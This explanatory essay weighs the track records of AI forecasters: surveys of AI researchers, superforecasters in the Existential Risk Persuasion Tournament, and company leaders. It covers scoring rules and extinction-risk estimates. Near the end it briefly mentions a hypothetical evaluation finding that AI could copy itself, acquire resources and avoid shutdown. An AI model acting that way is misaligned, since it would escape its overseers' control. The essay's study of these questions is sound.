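# Whose AI forecasts deserve trust: expert surveys, superforecasters or compute-based models?

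## What is being forecast, and how a forecaster can be checked

AI forecasting estimates when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, and how likely it is to do great harm once it does. Governments, companies and charities plan around these estimates, which differ widely, so they need a way to decide which forecasters to trust. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In spring 2026, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?") (Lee, 2026).

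There are three main places to look. Surveys collect the opinions of the people who build or study AI. Tournaments and panels put the same sort of question to superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions a year or less ahead, were among the most accurate. Compute-based models start from measured trends in computing power, spending or test results, and the modeller calculates when those trends will cross some threshold that stands for very capable AI. (Choosing the threshold is usually a judgement too.)

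### Dates, dangers and definitions

Forecasting when very capable AI will arrive is different from forecasting how likely it is to cause disaster, and answering one question does little to answer the other. Someone may expect such AI next year and think it almost certainly harmless, or expect it in 2060 and think it will probably kill everyone.

Forecast dates also depend heavily on the milestone being forecast. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour, in the same surveys, is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, but each forecaster sets a different test for it. Transformative AI is defined by its effects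 rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation. Rewording a question can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

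Still, definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of respondents, mostly early in their AI careers, who answered a question with the same HLMI wording. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' median. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

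A forecast with no definition at all is worse, because nobody can ever mark it right or wrong. Lee makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose last prediction is simply "AGI 2027". The panel that answered 2050 was given a fuller definition, AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a human costs. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues falls between the two. Their "superhuman AI researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition depends on what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face.

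### Scoring a forecast

Once a question has a clear test and a deadline, scoring is easy. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and what happened:

(f − x)²

The score is (f − x)², where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast whether an AI will win a competition by a given year. One says 10% and the other says 25%. If the AI wins, their scores are (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. If it loses, they score 0.01 and 0.06. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

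Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, their expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

One question shows very little about a forecaster's skill, so researchers average results over many questions. They can then measure two skills separately, calibration and refinement. Calibration means that things a person calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Refinement means distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. A person who gives the long-run average for every question can be perfectly calibrated but have no refinement, which makes the forecasts quite useless.

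This method can't usefully test forecasts of human extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert (a participant chosen for knowledge of a subject, not for forecasting skill) gave 3%. If humanity survives to 2100, those forecasts will score about 0.00001 and 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the difference between them is smaller than the noise in the score for almost any other question. If AI does cause extinction, the forecasts would score 0.99 and 0.94, but nobody would be alive to calculate the scores.

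Changing the scoring rule does not help much. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% probability of survival and the experts' figure implies 97%, so a century of survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two would end the century about 51% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

Forecasts of catastrophes short of extinction can be checked afterwards, but if no catastrophe happens, the worse forecasters may score better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts made in 1997 about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had put the chance within ten years at 5% on average, and non-specialists at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. Had one happened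 before 2007, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). For extreme risks the study recommends a logarithmic score, −ln(f) when the event happens, where f is the forecast probability. This penalises dismissing a real danger far more heavily. If an event happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% get almost the same Brier score (0.998 and 0.980), but logarithmic scores of 6.9 and 4.6. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a better incentive, but it still can't tell them apart unless the event happens.

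The most obvious indirect check is a forecaster's accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. This helps only if accurate forecasters tend to favor one answer to the long-range question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Across the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, it found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk, so short-run accuracy does not yet show which long-range view to trust.

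Comparing a forecaster with a simple rule helps show whether a good record came only from easy questions. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that anyone can build up a good record with forecasts such as "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion". A forecaster should at least beat "nothing will change", "the trend will continue" or the base rate (how often such things usually happen).

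Some aspects of a forecaster's reasoning can also be measured, such as whether they compound probabilities correctly. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year, and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Some people mistakenly add the yearly chances and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in proliferation, who were the more accurate group on that subject, also came closest to the correct compounding. But a forecaster can compound correctly from a bad starting number, so this check is better for identifying poor forecasts than for confirming good ones.

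### Forecasts over decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators identified superforecasters in a series of tournaments called the Good Judgment Project, where, by Muehlhauser's account, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Superforecasters are more accurate than ordinary people, but not enormously so. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting accuracy, while ordinary people average 62.8. On that scale, constant 50-50 answers earn 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Skill at forecasting geopolitics also does not automatically carry over to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had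 underestimated it most.

Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large sets of old long-range forecasts, to learn whether anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead. He found a few, with serious flaws, and commissioned a new one, which was also hard to learn from. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 could fit the early internet in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Most forecasts also came without probabilities, which are needed to judge a forecaster who was right half the time, because that is a good result at 50% confidence and a terrible one at 90%. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises ever went back to check the results. This lack of scoring doesn't show that long-range forecasting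 fails.

The 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence to appear since. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022 the answers were in. The average Brier scores were:

| Question and range | Specialists | Non-specialists | Base rate | "No change" |
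|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Specialists in proliferation kept a clear lead at 25 years, even over a base rate that the researchers had calculated with hindsight. Specialists in border disputes had no lead at any forecast range. Both groups did much better than guessing, whereas in popular accounts of Tetlock's earlier work, including Harford's, experts barely beat dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading of the earlier work.

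This evidence is limited. The samples are tiny, and only three countries on the list went nuclear: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success. Specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear, and it had not declared a bomb. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, the researchers concede that if every question had been as hard as Iran, expertise would have added almost no value.

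The same reply discusses political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion about why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Building a bomb has well-defined requirements, so a specialist can learn what to look for, whereas borders move for many different local reasons. AI arguably has features of both, since chips and spending can be counted but nobody has a list of what else human-level AI requires. The proliferation experts also had a base rate because several countries had already built a bomb, but there is no base rate for AGI.

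### The record of AI predictions

People have long been predicting the year human-level AI will arrive, however. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range.

The predicted years varied widely, and experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. But many clustered in one range. Of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those already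 proved wrong.

Part of that conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The comparison instead used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, both groups included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

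Armstrong then re-sorted the data into four groups and counted predictions 10 to 25 years ahead. These made up 54% of predictions from researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. The bulge in that range is still there, but mostly among AGI researchers and futurists. Other AI researchers were nearly as likely to predict more than 75 years (23%) as 10 to 25.

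AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version of the same collection, with 65 predictions left after the removal of duplicates and other doubtful entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public statements also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them, which is a fair reason to prefer surveys to collections of public statements.

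The data also allow a test of the Maes-Garreau law, a popular and cynical theory that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before their own death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who reportedly plotted public predictions of when minds would be uploaded into computers against the year each predictor would turn seventy, and found that they matched, but nobody kept the data. The theory fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The cleaned-up data show almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI. The theory could still hold for uploading, because uploading might save the predictor's life and human-level AI might not.

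The bulge is the more serious worry, because a person who says "about twenty years" in every decade tells us nothing about AI. Some recent medians fall inside it. The surveyed researchers' 2023 median for HLMI was 2047, and the panel's 2026 median for AGI was 2050, both 24 years away. But the researchers' median in 2022 was 2060, 38 years away, and a fixed habit of saying twenty-odd years would not produce such a large change.

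## Surveys of AI researchers, and the predictions of company leaders

The 2060 and 2047 medians come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Both dates are calculated from individual responses, and some choices in that calculation affect the results much more than others.

### From three answers to one date

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They emailed the 18,459 people with working addresses, offering $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and 2,778 (15%) took part. For the smaller 2022 survey, they contacted a random half of the authors at two of the conferences, and 738 (17%) took part.

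For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities, and say how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed dates, and give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last date is 40 years, an old mistake that the team kept for consistency.)

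Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve rises from zero towards 100%, often with a long tail, and two numbers define it, its shape and its scale. Suppose that someone answering in 2023 gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists 5, 20 and 50 years as the median answers to this version of the question. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.6 and a scale of 15.4 years fits these answers well, giving 9.5%, 50.6% and 89.7% at those points. It also gives probabilities for years not covered by the question, such as 59% by 2047.

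The last step is to average everybody's curves, year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here F₁(t) is the probability that the first person's curve gives for year t, and n is the number of people. If there were only two other respondents, and their curves gave 5% and 86% for 2047, the average would be (59 + 5 + 86) / 3 = 50%. The headline forecast would be a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, as it was in the real survey.

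The first three surveys produced these dates. The counts are smaller than the totals above because each person answers a random selection of the questions.

| Survey | Answers on HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Answers on full automation | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2116 |

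The HLMI date moved by one year in the first six years, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because researchers who published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the other respondents.

### How much the wording and the averaging matter

In all three surveys, the predicted date for full automation of labour was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Before people predicted full automation, they had to make predictions for truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace, Stewart and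 colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, add that some people may have been predicting when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to. The raw answers are as far apart as the fitted curves. Among people asked about fixed dates, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years but only a 10% chance of full automation within 50.

Forecasts also change a lot when respondents are given dates and asked for probabilities, instead of being given probabilities and asked for dates. In 2023, this moved the 50% point for HLMI from 17 years away to 34. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey team combines them.

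This makes any single date from the survey hard to take literally, and a difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different wording means very little. Changes over time are more informative when the wording stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked the same HLMI question in 2022 and 2023, so the 13-year fall probably reflects a real change in researchers' views.

Adamczewski checked whether the calculation was also distorting the answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match a respondent's three answers exactly, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, though, the combined forecast hardly changed.

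The choice between the mean and the median matters more. For the three respondents above, the median for 2047 is 59%, compared with a mean of 50%. In the real data, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it. A few people who expect HLMI very soon pull the mean up in the early years, and people who think it may never come hold it down later. Adamczewski uses the median but reports very low confidence that it is an improvement.

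He also pools the HLMI and full automation answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One reason for pooling is that other writers tend to quote only the earlier date. Six of the seven papers he found that cited either result gave HLMI alone. The pooled date is a compromise between two answers that contradict each other, so there is no strong reason to believe 2073 either. The spread of answers is probably more useful. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%.

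### The extinction answers

The survey put four questions about extremely bad outcomes. Everyone got the general one about the long-run effects of HLMI, plus one of the other three at random. The 2023 results were:

| Wording | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
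| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the plain extinction-or-disempowerment wording. The mean for the general question was 9%.

The medians are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are evidently rough. One reader of AI Impacts' summary guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". It is also somewhat unclear what respondents were imagining, since "disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone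 is still alive.

Other surveys agree only loosely. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found a median estimate of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. Michael and colleagues asked 327 language-technology researchers in 2022 whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The even-chance date is close to the 2023 result, though the AI Impacts surveys in between put it over a decade later.

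Opinion on what to do may have shifted further. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys' questions differed.

### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

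A commenter on AI Impacts' summary objected that the survey's 15% response rate was too low, since leading medical journals expect more than 60%, and that researchers unworried by AI had probably ignored the invitation. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is normal for such a large mailing (another large survey of AI researchers got 4%), and that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit at the extinction questions.

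Her most convincing evidence comes from people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Another commenter calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the true share giving 10% or more would be about 20% instead of 40%. Even with a bias that severe, many researchers would still be worried.

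Some groups were less likely to respond. Industry researchers, who are more likely to have seen the newest systems, were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Even a representative sample would give biased forecasts if AI researchers as a whole are biased. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of this kind may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

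Grace mostly concedes the point about forecasting skill. Individual answers differ so much that most of them must be far from correct, and she recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on somebody's guess, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The survey also disproves the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. These are good reasons to run the survey, though they don't support its estimate of 2047.

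### Milestones that AI has since reached

A better test is to look at the survey's narrower predictions, some of which have come due early.

| Milestone | 50% date (survey year) | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay worth a high grade | 2026 (2016) | 2023 |
| Building a website that takes payments, from scratch | by 2028 (2023) | about 2025 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | by 2033 (2023) | 2025 |
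| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 (2023) | 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023), about 2054 (2024) | 2026 |

Some of the dates in the last column are judgement calls. GPT-4 could write the essay in 2023, and coding agents could build the website by about 2025. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. The 2026 date for the theorem question is arguable, because the question's full wording also requires the AI to think up the theorems and to do so routinely.

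The last row is the worst miss. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. By Todd's account, their median date for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, was about 2054, a wait of 29 years. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, and in November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them all, was also proved with AI. The survey's wording rules out human help, which may disqualify some of these results but surely not all.

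Their doubts were not unusual. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by December 2027. By 2025 some specialists were more hopeful. Sarma and colleagues report that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a continuing survey, a quarter of the experts gave a Millennium Prize solution by 2040 a chance of about 81% or more, though another quarter gave it 30% or less.

The table is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because it includes only milestones that AI has already reached, and forecasts of those can hardly turn out too early. The survey also counts a task as "feasible" if a top laboratory could do it within a year by trying, so when a predicted date passes without success, someone can always say that no laboratory tried. Still, for 15 of the 18 tasks that appear in all three surveys, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016, even though AI was speeding up at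 about that time.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that experts generally predict much less progress than these leaders do. Leaders see systems months before the public does, and they know how much computing power they are about to buy. They also need investors, customers and staff, and predictions of rapid progress help attract all three.

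In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest. In October 2026 Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the news site Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). That is a year after the deadline, although Claude may have passed 90% earlier.

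This evidence also comes from only one company. Anthropic's engineers get the newest models first and know them better than anyone, and the company has a commercial reason to use its own product. A bank that runs on forty-year-old payment software is in a very different position. A 90% share of code also doesn't mean that AI has taken over 90% of the work. If programmers wrote as much as before and AI added nine times that amount, the AI share would be 90%. Some of this is probably happening at Anthropic, which reported over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. Amodei's prediction was about code in general, and it failed, although it came true at Anthropic at most a year late.

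In Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Assuming that events they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting in July 2025 the progress in mathematics that most people failed to foresee. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

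*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, marks well-known predictions as hits or misses, and its grades are harsher. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, the only hit was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's prediction about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

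These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The website counts a forecast that came true a few months late as a miss, just like one that was completely wrong, and it picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the rashest. Todd allows for delay, but he scored a period of unusually fast progress, when the boldest forecasters tend to look good whether or not they have any insight. His rule is also hard to apply to longer forecasts. If a leader predicts AGI in two years, it should arrive within three if delays are usually up to a year, but it could take six if they grow in proportion to the length of the forecast.

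## Superforecasters against domain experts: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI Impacts respondents gave their answers in about 16 minutes and never had to defend them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people (89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts) forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources, and offered them money for arguing well about those threats. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the 80 must be the experts.

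### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the institute, described the design in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated its own again. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words in total.

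Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For questions that would resolve soon, the institute set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus payable in 2100 would have given people in 2022 little incentive, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each person gave their own forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were. The rationale is that someone who expects a group to think carefully should predict that its answer will be near the truth.

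Karger's team had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions. A third got no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unrewarded one. This is decent evidence for using the method on short-range questions, but much weaker evidence for using it on questions about 2100, because if the target group is wrong, the method rewards whoever best predicts its mistake. The tournament medians people usually quote are the participants' own answers, which earned nothing directly.

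### The forecasts

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The AI questions, which counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, produced these medians:

| By | Catastrophe, AI experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
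|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |

Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so the much-quoted 3% comes from a small group.

Experts were more alarmed than superforecasters about some risks, but both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger points out that this is the risk with the best historical data, which suggests that the groups disagree where there is no base rate to rely on.

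In their written arguments about AI, sceptics said that progress might stall without new breakthroughs, that people would refuse to hand critical systems to a risky AI, and that killing everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places. Worried participants answered that handing over control would be too efficient for people to resist, that safety research was falling behind, and that an AI trying to kill everyone might need to succeed only once.

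Timing explains part of the gap. The median expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour, or would change the world as much as if it could. When a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that this had happened, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the table because fewer people took the survey.) So even if the two groups had agreed about when such AI would arrive, the experts' median would still have been about six times as high.

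It is also unclear how literally to take these small numbers. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then showed the same people the odds of some rare events and asked again, and their median fell to one in 30 million. Some were picking the lowest number on the list, so the second answer is no more trustworthy than the first. The effect would probably be smaller for superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, and for experts, many of whom had already settled on a number. Nobody had checked this by the time of the interview.

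Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, and many of its results depend on whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. Their disagreement matters less for some decisions. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

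### Why debate changed so little

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. After four months of debate, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger isn't sure that persuasion caused even this limited convergence, since news about AI safety may have reassured the experts.

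The format was partly to blame. Karger saw experts cite the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk and superforecasters reply that this was one philosopher's opinion. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the argument had faded from memory. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A biology expert wrote elsewhere that rules against sharing dangerous information had made it harder to argue that engineered pathogens were a serious threat. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

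*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that participants' forecasts did not converge because people looked for evidence that they were already right instead of weighing the evidence impartially. This may be especially likely on questions whose answers will come too late for a wrong forecast to hurt the forecaster's reputation. The paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were, which supports this explanation.

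The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks the danger lies in much more capable future systems would forecast the same way. The second is harder to explain without bias. It also fits the reciprocal scores, which show that people who better predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, put it at 0.24%. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other at length.

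### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a trial in April and May 2023 of a better format, which should have helped if the tournament's clumsy format had been the main obstacle. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were very concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and practised summarising each other's arguments, which they did well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

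The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the arguments.

The institute also asked both sides to look for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants, or 5%. The effect is small partly because the sceptics gave a positive finding only about a 1% chance. Such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, so the average increase they expected was 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.009 percentage points.

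The two groups agreed more than these numbers suggest. Both thought AI would very likely outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They disagreed about the speed of change. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

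This disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Its members were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see the dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

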